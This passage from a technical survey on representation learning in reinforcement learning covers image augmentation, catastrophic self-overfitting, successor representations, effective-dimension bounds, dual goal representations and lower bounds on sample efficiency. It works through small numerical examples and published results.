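and the critic fits this target on M shifted copies of the current image. If K is 2 and the two copies of the next image have estimated values of 4 and 5, the target uses 4.5. With K = M = 1, DrQ is the same as RAD apart from the type of augmentation and some settings. All the versions tested improved on soft actor-critic without augmentation. A later version, in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021), makes the shift by adding a border of 4 pixels to an 84-by-84 image, repeating the pixels at its edge, and then cutting out a random 84-by-84 crop. This gives 81 possible positions.

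Laskin, Srinivas and colleagues (2020), in *Can RL from pixels be as efficient as RL from state?*, argue that RAD, the simpler method, outperforms CURL because it trains only for reward, while CURL must balance reward against the contrastive task. They expect CURL to do better when rewards are rare or absent, because RAD then has almost nothing to learn from, whereas the contrastive loss works on any images the agent has collected.

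The comparison also slightly favours the image-based agents, because the coordinate-based agents used no augmentation. Laskin and colleagues found that augmentation also helps agents that learn from coordinates. On tasks from another suite, OpenAI Gym, they multiplied the coordinates by random factors during training. Soft actor-critic's average score rose from 4,036 to 4,554 for a cheetah and from −383 to 806 for a walker, though scores varied widely across the four runs in each average.

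### How a shift makes nearby images share a prediction

An agent that trains on shifted copies of an image, all with the same target, learns to give them similar values. In the sliding-dot example, five frames with known values covered only 35 of the 81 positions when distance was measured in pixels. If the agent also stores copies of each frame shifted by up to 4 pixels, all with the original value, each frame covers 15 positions and the five together cover 75. The mean error over the whole row then falls from 0.16 to 0.07, close to the error of 0.05 with coordinates.

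The shifted copies have slightly wrong labels, because a dot 4 pixels away has a value 0.05 higher or lower. This error is acceptable for a small shift, but not for every alteration. *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent that earns reward for moving right. If the image is rotated, the reward may no longer match it. Choosing an augmentation therefore means assuming which images should have the same value, much as choosing an encoding did in the ant maze.

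Learning to ignore shifts may not be the main reason shifts help in DeepMind Control. Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, point out that the camera in these tasks is fixed relative to the agent, so the agent never has to cope with a shifted view and should gain little from learning to ignore one. They also switched the shifts off after training an agent on the cheetah for 500,000 steps. Its performance improved slightly, whereas an agent that never had shifts made no consistent progress. The first agent may have kept an invariance it had already learned, so this test does not rule out that explanation, but it shows that shifts matter most early in training.

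### What temporal-difference learning does to the encoder

Cetin and colleagues looked for the cause in a small offline experiment. They collected 15,000 transitions from a cheetah that acted at random, and the best trajectory had a return of 10.8. They trained a critic on this fixed data, then trained a policy to maximise the critic's values. Shifts mattered while the critic was learning, but made no apparent difference when the agent used them only during exploration or only while training the policy.

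| What the critic learned from | Return of the final policy |
|---|---|
| Images with shifts | 86.5 |
| Coordinates | 79.1 |
| Images, with a frozen encoder taken from the agent with shifts | 77.6 |
| Images, with a frozen random encoder | 43.6 |
| Images, with rewards rescaled | 38.6 |
| Images, with targets that add up ten real rewards | 36.5 |
| Images, with no changes | 9.2 |

An untrained, random encoder did far better than one trained on images without shifts. So the images contained enough information, and training damaged the encoder.

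The problem starts with the temporal-difference targets, which early in training consist mostly of the critic's own noise, because its estimates are random and the cheetah's rewards are small and rare. A convolutional encoder is flexible enough to fit that noise, and without shifts it did so almost immediately. The critic's estimates correlated almost perfectly with its own targets but less well with the actual returns. Its training error was a tenth of the error with shifts, even though the policy was much worse. Cetin and colleagues call this catastrophic self-overfitting. Making the rewards larger and building the targets from more real rewards both reduced the problem, as this explanation predicts.

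Shifts interrupt the process inside the encoder. A convolutional layer produces a grid of features, each computed from a small patch of the image with the same filters. During training, every feature receives a gradient, which indicates how it should change to reduce the error. Neighbouring features are computed from almost the same patch, so their gradients should be similar. Without shifts, the gradients changed sharply from one feature to the next, and these changes stayed in the same places from batch to batch, so they accumulated in the filters.

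A random shift of up to 4 pixels is larger than the distance between neighbouring patches, so it sends each cell's gradient through a patch that would otherwise belong to one of its neighbours. Averaged over many random shifts, noisy gradients such as +1, −1, +1 and −1 in four adjacent cells roughly cancel, while consistent gradients such as 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 remain almost unchanged.

To test this explanation, Cetin and colleagues smoothed the gradients directly. Their method, A-LIX, replaces each feature with a random weighted average of neighbouring features, without altering the images. It adjusts the width of the average during training according to how uneven the gradients are. On 15 medium and hard DeepMind Control tasks, A-LIX learned faster and reached higher scores than the best method with shifts, so an agent can get the benefit of shifts without seeing shifted images. On 26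 Atari games with about two hours of play each, its mean score was 0.75, compared with 0.36 for DrQ, on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1.

The encoder trained without shifts was also less smooth, with features on average 2.85 times more sensitive to small changes in the image. However, Cetin and colleagues found in further tests that low sensitivity was a by-product of stable training rather than the cause of the improvement. A smooth embedding and good performance appeared together here because both depended on the critic learning from rewards instead of its own noise. Most of this analysis used a single task, the cheetah, but A-LIX succeeded across two suites, which suggests that the problem is more general.

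### The same puzzle with more pictures

DeepMind Control tests an agent in the environment where it trained, and each task always looks the same. Later experiments added distracting video backgrounds or, as in Procgen, new levels. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* changes only how many different images can represent the same state.

de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, used the classic puzzle in which a player slides eight tiles around a three-by-three grid. The tiles are pieces of a photograph, and the agent has to restore the picture. Each training run has a fixed pool of photographs, and each episode uses one of them. The puzzle always has about 181,000 arrangements, the same four moves and the same rewards. With a pool of ten photographs, however, every arrangement has ten different images. An agent that received the arrangement as coordinates would notice no difference.

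The table gives the number of training steps, in millions, that an agent needed to solve 80% of its puzzles. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Agent | 1 photograph | 5 photographs | 10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.03 |
| With augmentation | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| With CURL | 0.46 | 1.56 | 5.24 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.42 | 1.23 | 1.44 |

DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on imagined experience. Augmentation helped more as the pool grew, but the type of augmentation differed from that used in DeepMind Control. De Oliveira and colleagues searched for the most effective alterations and chose turning some images grey and shuffling the colour channels. This makes sense for a puzzle, where colour does not affect the correct move.

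CURL slowed learning, and the slowdown grew with the number of photographs, possibly because its loss treats any two different observations as a mismatch. If two puzzles have the same arrangement but different photographs, the agent should make the same move in both, yet CURL pushes their representations apart. Such pairs become more common with more photographs. De Oliveira and colleagues did not test this explanation. An agent that trained its encoder with a behavioural metric needed 2.13 million steps with ten photographs, about as many as plain soft actor-critic.

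De Oliveira and colleagues froze each trained encoder and tested how accurately a single-layer network could read the arrangement from its output. Agents whose encoders allowed more accurate readings tended to have needed fewer steps to learn (a correlation of −0.81). For soft actor-critic, the accuracy was 100% with one photograph and 98% with five.

None of the agents learned to solve the puzzle in general. Their success rate on photographs from outside the training pool was close to zero, even after training on as many as 100 photographs. Augmentation also did not reliably improve their performance on altered versions of familiar photographs. With a pool of ten, the agent with augmentation solved 30% of these puzzles, while plain soft actor-critic solved 46%. In terms of the covering argument, each new photograph adds a separate copy of the state space, and the reward does not train the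 encoder to align these copies for pictures it has never seen.

### Learning from coordinates first

The 2020 scores are dated and cover only six fairly short tasks. A more recent comparison suggests that learning from images is still much harder when the task is hard. *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a policy that acts from images. One trains it directly by reinforcement learning. The other first trains a teacher on coordinates with soft actor-critic, then trains a student to copy the teacher from images. The student chooses the actions and learns to reduce the squared difference between them and the actions the teacher would have taken in the same situations. Because the student trains on the states it reaches itself, it avoids the problem the imitation agents had in the ant maze,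 where they drifted into states missing from their data.

Mu and colleagues tested both approaches on 16 tasks: eight with robot arms, three with a dexterous hand, and five from DeepMind Control. They called a task easy if an agent given coordinates mastered it within 4 million steps. The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 100, except in the last row, where the maximum is 1,000.

| Tasks | Coordinates first, then imitation | Direct training from images |
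|---|---|---|
| Eight easy tasks | 67 | 68 |
| Eight hard tasks | 66 | 21 |
| Five DeepMind Control tasks | 475 | 459 |

On the hard tasks, the student did well with the same images on which direct training failed, so the images contained enough information to act on, and a network could extract it. The difficulty was in learning to extract that information and learning to act at the same time. Mu and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients during exploration prevent the encoder from learning properly, which is similar to Cetin and colleagues' explanation. But in Mu and colleagues' direct method, only the policy received images. The critic received coordinates, so the noise cannot have come from a critic that overfitted to pixels.

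These figures measure the gap differently from the 2020 scores. The direct method had the advantage of coordinates for its critic but did not use augmentation, which might have raised its scores. Imitation did not clearly save simulator steps on the easy tasks once the teacher's training was counted, though it usually took less computing time because the first stage needed no images.

### Crystals: a shift that changes the state

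*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues, 2026) provides another test of image shifts, using a laboratory task in which an agent learns to align crystals. An X-ray beam hits the crystal and produces a pattern of spots, which the agent sees as an 84-by-84 image. The agent then chooses two rotation angles for the robot arm that holds the crystal. Its goal is to bring an axis of symmetry to within five degrees of the beam.

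Oppliger and colleagues trained soft actor-critic and DrM, a newer method for learning from images, on simulated patterns. They trained each algorithm with and without random shifts of up to 4 pixels. Over five runs, the shifts clearly helped both algorithms learn faster and perform better. The final agents, trained with DrM in simulation, also worked on real crystals, where they needed on average only one or two more rotations than in simulation.

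In this task, rotating the crystal moves the whole pattern sideways across the detector, so a shifted image looks much like an image of the crystal at a slightly different angle, for which the best rotation is also slightly different. Because the pattern's position matters, the benefit of shifting images can't come from learning to ignore it. The benefit could come from smoother gradients in the encoder, which is the explanation Oppliger and colleagues adopt, or from making similar orientations share a value, as with the sliding dot. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

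### A guarantee that does not depend on the number of pixels

These experiments raise the question of how much slower learning from images has to be. In *Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Latent Dynamics*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2024) partly answer it for environments whose hidden state has few dimensions. They assume that each image can come from only one state, and that nearby states and actions lead to similar rewards and similar probabilities for the next state. The agent chooses from a set of candidate encoders, one of which is correct.

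Under these assumptions, an agent can come within ε of the best possible reward after a number of episodes that grows roughly like

(1/ε)^(2d_s + 3d_a + 2),

where d_s is the number of state dimensions and d_a the number of action dimensions. The number of episodes also grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate encoders, but it does not depend on the number of possible images. With coordinates, the best possible exponent is d_s + d_a + 2. For a point that moves in a two-dimensional maze, with two-dimensional actions, the exponents are 12 for images and 6 for coordinates. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 4,096 in the first case and by 64 in the second. It is not known whether images really require the larger exponent or whether a better proof could reduce it.

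The assumption about transitions is strong. Song and colleagues compare two distributions of next states by their total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. In a simulator without noise, two nearby states usually lead to different next states with certainty, so the total variation is 1 however close the original states are. The guarantee therefore does not cover deterministic physics, though it does apply if the environment adds Gaussian noise to smooth motion.

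A weaker assumption, that only the optimal value functions are smooth, is enough for efficient learning from coordinates. Song and colleagues prove that it is not enough for images. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed grows with the smallest of three quantities, which are the number of candidate encoders itself, the square root of the number of possible images, and an exponential function of episode length. An agent reaches the optimal value function through a series of intermediate estimates. Smooth transitions make all these estimates smooth, but a smooth optimal value function does not guarantee this, so an encoder that can represent the final function may be unable to represent the earlier estimates.

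The practical version of Song and colleagues' method trains an encoder so that a second network can predict, from the embedding and the action, the average value of various functions at the next step. This second network has to be Lipschitz, so its predictions can change only gradually with the embedding. They tested the method on three small mazes in which the agent sees a 100 by 100 pixel image with a single bright pixel at its own position. As in the experiment of Liu and colleagues, any two different images are equally far apart in pixel distance. After training on 500,000 random moves, they sorted the embeddings into 16 clusters and coloured each position in the maze by its cluster. The clusters followed the walls, but ran across them when the Lipschitz constraint was removed. The constraint forces the encoder to separate two places on opposite sides of a wall because different moves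 are possible from each.

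## Grid worlds, Atari and mazes: representations built from how states follow one another

Song and colleagues' encoder separated the two sides of a wall because different moves are possible from each. A more direct way to get this separation is to describe each state by the states likely to follow it. In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) argued that how far an agent should generalise between two states depends on how similar their successors are, and proposed a representation based on this idea, now called the successor representation.

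### Counting future visits

For a fixed policy, the successor representation of a state lists the expected number of future visits to every state, where a visit t steps away counts as γ^t. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, with a row for each starting state and a column for each next state. The probabilities after t steps are then P^t, and the discounted total is

I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)^(−1),

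where I is the identity matrix, which counts the visit at the start.

Take four cells that form a square: A at the top left, B at the bottom left, C at the bottom right and D at the top right. A wall separates A from D, so the only route between them is A–B–C–D. At each step the agent moves one cell forward or back along this route with equal probability, and stays put if there is no such cell. The rows of P are (½, ½, 0, 0), (½, 0, ½, 0), (0, ½, 0, ½) and (0, 0, ½, ½). With γ = 0.9, the successor representation is:

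| Start | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Visits to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.97 | 2.63 | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| B | 2.63 | 3.21 | 2.29 | 1.87 |
| C | 1.87 | 2.29 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| D | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.63 | 3.97 |

Each row adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A is equally far from B and D in coordinates, but the Euclidean distance between table rows is 1.56 for A and B and 3.61 for A and D, because the wall separates A from D.

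Multiplying the matrix by the rewards gives the policy's value function. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in D and nothing elsewhere, the values are the last column. If the reward moves to B, the values are the column for B, and the agent has nothing new to learn about the maze. The agent doesn't need to know P to find the matrix. As Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021) explain in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, it can learn the matrix by temporal-difference learning, with a 1 for being in a given state in place of the reward.

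### Why the leading vectors respect walls

The full table has one column per state, so it is no more compact than a lookup table of values. Researchers therefore keep only its leading singular vectors. A singular value decomposition writes the table as a weighted sum of patterns over the states, and the patterns with the largest weights account for most of the table.

In the example P is symmetric, and these patterns are its eigenvectors, the vectors u for which Pu = λu. The entry of Pu for a state is the average of u over the possible next states, so when λ is close to 1, each state's entry is close to the average of its neighbours' entries. If the squared entries of u add up to 1, the expected squared change in u over one step, summed over all starting states, is 2(1 − λ). Each further step multiplies the pattern by γλ, so its weight in the successor representation is 1 + γλ + (γλ)² + …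 = 1/(1 − γλ), which is largest for the patterns that change most slowly from step to step.

| λ | Weight | Pattern over A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.71 | 2.75 | 0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50 |
| −0.71 | 0.61 | 0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27 |

This calculation uses only steps that the agent can take. No step crosses the wall, so the calculation does not keep the entries for A and D close, and the pattern with weight 2.75 puts them at opposite ends. The first two patterns alone approximate the values fairly well. With the reward in D, they give 1.33, 2.01, 2.99 and 3.67, while the true values are 1.53, 1.87, 2.63 and 3.97.

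For a random walk, these patterns are also known as proto-value functions. They vary smoothly along paths but can jump between neighbouring coordinates, as a value function does at a wall. *Shaping Proto-Value Functions via Rewards* (2015) gives the example of a task with walled rooms of 20 by 21 cells, where polynomials and other smooth functions of the coordinates cannot reproduce the jump. Computing the eigenvectors directly is infeasible in large state spaces, and *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods that train a neural network to approximate them from sampled transitions.

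The argument is exact only for a symmetric P. With one-way moves or an uneven policy, the singular vectors are no longer eigenvectors and may change faster from one state to the next. The representation also reflects a single policy, usually a random walk, whose transitions differ from those of an agent pursuing a goal.

### When the goal moves

*Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) tests how much such features help when only the reward changes. The agent keeps a fixed set of slowly varying eigenvectors and fits the immediate reward as a weighted sum of them. Multiplying each weight by 1/(1 − γλ) turns this sum into the long-term value, so learning a new goal requires only a linear regression.

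The environment was a 12 by 12 grid with 84 free cells, and the goal alternated between two locations every 250,000 steps. Over five runs, the agents with spectral features kept a near-maximal return through every change of goal. A deep Q-network and SimpleSF, an agent that learns its successor features with a network, lost most of their return at each change. The comparison is not quite even, because the spectral agents received their current cell as input, while the other two received an 84 by 84 pixel image of the grid.

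This method computes the values of the random walk, and the agent moves to where they are highest. In the four-cell example, the values rise along the route from A to D, so the agent finds the goal. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues prove that this works for any single goal when transitions are deterministic and the values are exact, but an agent that faces both positive and negative rewards can get trapped.

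They also found that the eigenvectors must cover pairs of states and actions. Features of states alone can represent the random walk's state values and still fail to represent the value of each action. This is because a wall can block one order of moves, so that moving right and then up ends in a different place than moving up and then right.

### Approximation, estimation and effective dimension

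Using fewer features reduces the number of samples needed, but the features may not capture part of the value function. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2022) derives a bound that describes this trade-off. An agent has k features for each of S states. It draws n states uniformly at random, observes one noisy return from each, and uses least squares to fit the value function as a weighted sum of the features. Beyond the noise that no method can remove, its expected squared error consists of approximation error, which remains even with the best possible weights, and estimation error, which comes from fitting the weights to only n samples.

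The estimation error depends on a quantity called the effective dimension:

d_eff = S × max over states i of ‖Π e_i‖².

Here e_i is the vector with a 1 for state i and 0 for all others, and Π projects a vector onto the space of functions that the features can represent. The squared length ‖Π e_i‖² is 1 if the features can represent e_i exactly. If this squared length is the same for every state, it equals k/S. The effective dimension therefore ranges from k, the number of independent features, to S, the number of states. When it is high, the values of the other states hardly constrain the value of at least one state, and the agent has to sample that state to get its value right.

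In the four-cell corridor, the first three patterns have an effective dimension of 3.71, because the two end cells differ from the middle two. Removing the wall turns the corridor into a ring of identical cells, and the effective dimension falls to exactly 3.

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ once

n ≥ 8 · d_eff · log(6k/δ).

With 10,000 states and δ = 0.05, an ideal representation with 20 features has d_eff = 20, and meeting the condition takes 8 × 20 × log(2,400), or about 1,250 samples. A lookup table has one feature per state, so k and d_eff are both 10,000, and meeting the condition takes 8 × 10,000 × log(1,200,000), or about 1.12 million samples. If 20 features had an effective dimension of 200, it would take about 12,500 samples.

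These are the sample sizes at which the guarantee starts to hold, which is not the same as the number an agent must use. For the lookup table, about 122,000 random draws are already enough to see every state at least once with 95% probability. In the other direction, reaching the threshold does not ensure a good estimate. The bound is

A + 384c · (d_eff/n) · A + 48σ² · (2k + 3c)/n + (64/3) · c² · (d_eff/n²) · M,

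where A is the approximation error, M is the largest squared approximation error at any single state, σ measures the noise in the returns, and c = log(3/δ). With the ideal 20 features and 1,250 samples, the second term alone is about 25 times A. It falls to the size of A only after some 31,000 samples. The bound is more useful for comparing representations than for planning how much data to collect.

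It also concerns a fairly easy problem, in which the features are fixed, the states are drawn uniformly, and each sample is a complete return. It does not cover agents that explore for themselves or temporal-difference learning, whose updates treat the smooth and rough components of a value function differently.

### Grids, rings and four rooms

Le Lan and colleagues tested the bound on environments with 400 states and γ = 0.99, using the leading singular vectors of the random walk's successor representation as features. They gave the states random rewards, sampled 300 states with replacement, and fitted the values, ten times for each environment. The clearest comparison is between a 20 by 20 grid and a torus, which is the same grid with opposite edges joined. The weights of their patterns are almost identical, so their approximation errors should be similar. But the effective dimension of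 the torus stays close to k as features are added, while that of the grid grows well beyond it. The values on the torus generalised significantly better. The two environments differ only at the grid's boundary, where states stand out in the same way as the ends of the corridor.

In an environment where every state leads to every other, error was lowest with a single constant feature and rose when more were added. Beyond the constant feature, there is no structure that varies slowly from state to state, so every extra feature describes differences between individual states.

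For the four-room maze, a grid that walls divide into four rooms with narrow doorways, they compared four kinds of features:

| Features | What they depend on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading vectors of the successor representation | Transitions | Generalised well, with a larger approximation error than the two below |
| Krylov basis (the rewards expected now, one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on) | Transitions and rewards | Best when the approximation error had to be small |
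| Bisimulation metric | Transitions and rewards | Smaller approximation error than the successor representation |
| Random features | Neither | Very large approximation error |

Among features with the same approximation error, those with a lower effective dimension gave more accurate values, as the bound predicts. The successor representation is thus not the best choice when the reward is known and fixed. It does not depend on the reward, so it uses features to represent differences between states that may not matter for the task.

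Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, trained two networks, F and B, whose product approximates the successor representation for a whole family of policies rather than only a random walk. The agent can then turn any reward into a policy without further training. In a four-room maze with 25 features, approximation error blurred the goal across neighbouring cells, and the agent often stopped right next to it. The blur was much weaker with 75 features. In a continuous maze with the agent's coordinates as input, states on opposite sides of a wall were far apart in a two-dimensional plot of the learned embedding. The method also worked from images in the Atari game Ms. Pacman, where success rose with the number of features and the best setting matched an agent trained specifically to reach goals. Each result comes from three runs.

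### Effective dimension in Atari agents

A deep network has no fixed features, but its last hidden layer serves the same purpose because the network computes its values as weighted sums of that layer's outputs. Le Lan and colleagues measured the effective dimension of this layer, which has 512 units, in five agents: two versions of the deep Q-network and three successors called Rainbow, IQN and M-IQN. Each agent played 60 Atari games for 200 million frames, with five runs per game. The researchers used a batch of 32,768 states from recorded play in place of the full set of states.

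Among the five agents, a higher score always went with a lower effective dimension. But five agents is a small sample, and they differ in many ways, any of which could both raise the score and lower the effective dimension, just as stable training produced both high scores and smooth embeddings in DeepMind Control.

So Le Lan and colleagues also intervened. They trained IQN offline, on 5% of a recorded dataset for each of 17 games, and added a penalty

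log Σ_i exp(‖φ(s_i)‖²)

over batches of 32 states, where φ(s_i) is the output of the hidden layer. The penalty falls mostly on the states with the largest outputs. It significantly raised the average return and lowered the effective dimension during the first 80 rounds of training. This supports the theory, though not cleanly. The effective dimension depends only on which functions the features can represent, so a network could shrink all its outputs and satisfy the penalty without changing it. The penalty also stopped a collapse in the number of independent features, which occurs in ordinary IQN, and Le Lan and colleagues say that this makes it hard to tell whether the gain came from better estimation or better approximation.

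### Goals described by travel time

Visits by a random walker indirectly measure how far apart two states are for an agent that knows the way to its goal. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) instead describes a goal by the time an optimal agent would need to reach it from every state. In the four-cell example, D becomes the list (3, 2, 1, 0) and A becomes (0, 1, 2, 3).

The travel time, or temporal distance, can be calculated from a value function. If an agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching goal g and then stops, the optimal value of state s is γ^d, where d is the distance from s to g. With γ = 0.9, a value of 0.729 means that g is three steps away. When transitions involve chance, the same formula defines the distance.

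Park and colleagues prove that the list contains enough information to act optimally, because the agent can look up the distance to the goal from each possible next state and choose the action that brings the goal closest. They also prove that the list is unaffected by noise in the observation. Two photographs of the same goal in different light have the same representation, because any given state is equally far from both. The proof assumes, as Song and colleagues did, that each image can come from only one state.

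Park and colleagues first tested exact distances on Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button switches that light and the adjacent ones. Boards that differ in five lights may be a single press apart, so the number of differing lights is a poor measure of how many presses separate two boards. They chose 64 random boards, computed the distance from each of them to every other board, and gave a deep Q-network those 64 numbers in place of the lights. The training data were 40,000 sequences of 25 random presses. On boards of 4 by 5 and 4 by 6 lights, the agent learned faster and reached more goals. The distances add no information to the lights, so the gain came from how the representation arranges that information, as with the tanh encoding in the ant maze.

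Exact distances are out of reach for a robot, so the practical method learns them from a fixed dataset:

1. One network turns the state into a vector ψ(s) and another turns the goal into a vector φ(g), usually of 256 numbers.
2. Implicit Q-learning trains both so that the inner product ψ(s)ᵀφ(g) matches the value of s when the goal is g.
3. A separate offline algorithm trains the policy, which receives the state in its original form and φ(g) as the goal.

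In the second step, the vector φ(g) must give the right value when paired with any state, so it is a compressed version of the full list of distances.

### Results on 13 coordinate-based tasks

Park and colleagues compared dual representations with the original goal and four other learned representations on 13 tasks from OGBench, a collection of offline goal-reaching problems. In eight tasks, a point, an ant or a humanoid moves through a maze, or the ant dribbles a football. In the other five, a robot arm moves cubes, rearranges objects or presses the buttons of a puzzle. They used three algorithms to train the policy: GCIVL, which learns a value function, CRL, which contrasts pairs of states, and GCFBC, which imitates the dataset. Average success rates over all 13 tasks were higher with dual representations than with original goals: 41% against 34% for GCIVL, 39% against 33% for CRL, and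 23% against 20% for GCFBC. Dual representations had the highest average with all three algorithms, though one other representation tied with them under GCFBC.

Splitting the averages by type of task shows where the gain came from:

| Policy training | Mazes and football: original goal | Mazes and football: dual | Robot arm: original goal | Robot arm: dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | 37 | 36 | 30 | 50 |
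| CRL | 46 | 46 | 11 | 27 |
| GCFBC | 28 | 31 | 8 | 11 |

With GCIVL and CRL, the entire improvement came from the robot arm tasks. The argument about walls would lead us to expect gains in the mazes, where coordinates and travel time disagree most visibly. Perhaps a maze goal is simple enough for the policy network to use as it is, while objects on a table can differ from their goal arrangement in many ways that take very different amounts of work to fix. Park and colleagues do not test this explanation.

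Two of their other comparisons help show whether distance in the embedding itself matters. In one, they computed the value from the Euclidean distance between the state and goal vectors, so that travel time became literal distance. This lowered GCIVL's average from 42% to 38%. Euclidean distance is the same in both directions, while travel time need not be, and the inner product can represent a wider class of functions. In the other, they took the policy directly from the learned value ψ(s)ᵀφ(g), without training a separate value function. Performance fell on five of six tasks but rose from 28% to 58% in the large ant maze. Travel time therefore helped in that maze, and the usual method did not make full use of it.

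Park and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the goals at test time in three environments. Agents with dual representations were more robust to this noise than agents with the original goals, in line with the theory, although the noise was in the coordinates and not in an image background.

### Images, and a failure on the puzzles

The results split sharply on the seven image-based tasks, where the agent sees both its surroundings and the goal as 64 by 64 pixel images. The numbers are percentage success rates over four runs with GCIVL.

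| Task | Original goal image | Dual representation |
|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, medium | 66 | 78 |
| Ant maze, large | 26 | 40 |
| One cube | 53 | 58 |
| Two cubes | 9 | 9 |
| Several objects | 25 | 26 |
| Button puzzle, 3 by 3 | 22 | 0 |
| Button puzzle, 4 by 4 | 65 | 0 |

The dual representation has the lower average over all seven tasks, 30% against 38%. The other four learned representations also scored zero on both puzzles. When GCIVL trained the policy on the versions with coordinates, the dual representation matched the original goal on the smaller puzzle, at 5%, and beat it on the larger one, 23% to 14%. Travel time is therefore not necessarily a bad description of a puzzle.

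Park and colleagues suspected that the failure came from how the network combines the current image with the goal image. An agent with the original goal stacks the two images and passes them through one convolutional network, which can compare them button by button. An agent with a learned representation first compresses the goal into a vector without seeing the current state. To test this explanation, they made the agent with the original goal image encode the two images separately. Its success rates on the two puzzles dropped from 22% and 65% to zero, so separate encoding is enough to cause the failure. It is not yet known whether a dual representation would solve the puzzles without separate encoding, because the method currently needs a vector that depends only on the goal.

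### Features that are good but not good enough

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that an agent can learn very slowly when its features represent the value function only approximately. This qualifies the evidence so far, which suggests that an agent should learn quickly if its features can represent the value function.

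The environment is a deterministic binary tree with H levels. The agent starts at the top and goes left or right at each level. Only one of the 2^(H−1) states at the bottom gives a reward of 1, and all other states give 0. With 20 levels there are 524,288 states at the bottom, and an agent that tries a new one in each episode needs about 262,000 episodes on average to find the reward.

Suppose each state has a random feature vector of length close to 1. In enough dimensions, random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the inner product of any two is at most some small δ. On the order of H/δ² dimensions suffice, even though the number of states grows like 2^H. At each level, only the state on the path to the reward has an optimal value of 1, and all the others have 0. If the agent used that state's feature vector as its weights, it would predict about 1 for that state and at most δ for the others.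 The features can therefore represent the optimal value function to within about δ, wherever the reward is. But because they were chosen without regard to the reward, they contain no information about its location.

The theorem says that any algorithm that finds a policy within ½ of the best, with probability 0.9, needs a number of episodes proportional to at least

min( S, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16) ),

where S is the number of states and d the number of features. For 20 levels and δ = 0.1, the third term reaches 2^20, about a million, once d is around 22,000. Predicting the policy instead of the values does not help. Du and colleagues construct a second family of trees in which the best action is an exact linear function of the features, with a clear margin, and the agent still needs exponentially many episodes.

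This does not contradict the bound of Le Lan and colleagues, which concerns the error averaged over states. In a tree with 20 levels, predicting a value of 0 everywhere is wrong in only 20 of about a million states. The mean squared error is just 0.00002, but the prediction does not help the agent choose actions. Du and colleagues trace the difficulty to this mismatch, since the agent does not know in which states its predictions have to be accurate.

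Nearly orthogonal vectors of equal length are all about equally far apart, as states are under the metric that isolates every state. But a successor representation would not help the agent, because the theorem holds even if the agent knows the whole tree in advance, and a representation built from transitions alone adds nothing to that knowledge. Two neighbouring states at the bottom of the tree can have different rewards even though they have the same past.

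Several extra assumptions remove the problem:

- **Exact features in a deterministic environment.** If the features represent the optimal values without error, each observed value is an exact equation for the weights, and d independent equations per level determine them all. An error of δ spoils these equations.
- **Data from the right states.** If the agent can start from a distribution of states that covers where a good policy goes, average accuracy is enough.
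- **A stronger approximation of the transitions.** The features must predict the whole distribution of next states accurately in total variation. A small error in each separate probability is not enough, because a million small errors can add up to a large one.
- **Demonstrations.** If the best action is a linear function of the features, an agent that watches an expert needs only polynomially many samples to imitate it. In the tree, one demonstration gives the path away.

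An exact linear representation helps less when transitions involve chance. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) report that Weisz and colleagues proved in 2020 that an agent may need a number of samples exponential in d even when the optimal Q-function is an exact linear function of d features. Wang and colleagues then showed that an agent learning by interaction may still need exponentially many samples even if the value of the best action in every state exceeds that of the second best by a constant margin.

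How much this matters in practice depends on the environment. The lower bound can never exceed the number of states, so it is harmless in a grid with 84 cells, where many routes lead to the same place. It becomes serious when routes rarely rejoin and rewards are rare. The Atari and robot experiments fall in between, and many of them avoid the worst case because their agents learn from recorded data that already contain useful behaviour.

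## The jumping task: generalising from 18 training levels

Successor representations and travel times compare states within one environment. They cannot relate states in separate levels of a game, because no sequence of actions leads from one level to another. An agent that must play new levels needs another way to identify similar states across levels. The jumping task, a very simple video game, isolates this problem.

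### One jump per level

A block with two actions, right and jump, has to cross the screen from left to right and jump over an obstacle. It clears the obstacle only if it jumps at one exact distance from it. Otherwise it hits the obstacle and the episode ends. Levels differ only in the position of the obstacle and the height of the floor. In *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) used 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights, which makes 286 levels. They trained agents on 18 of these and tested them on the other 268.

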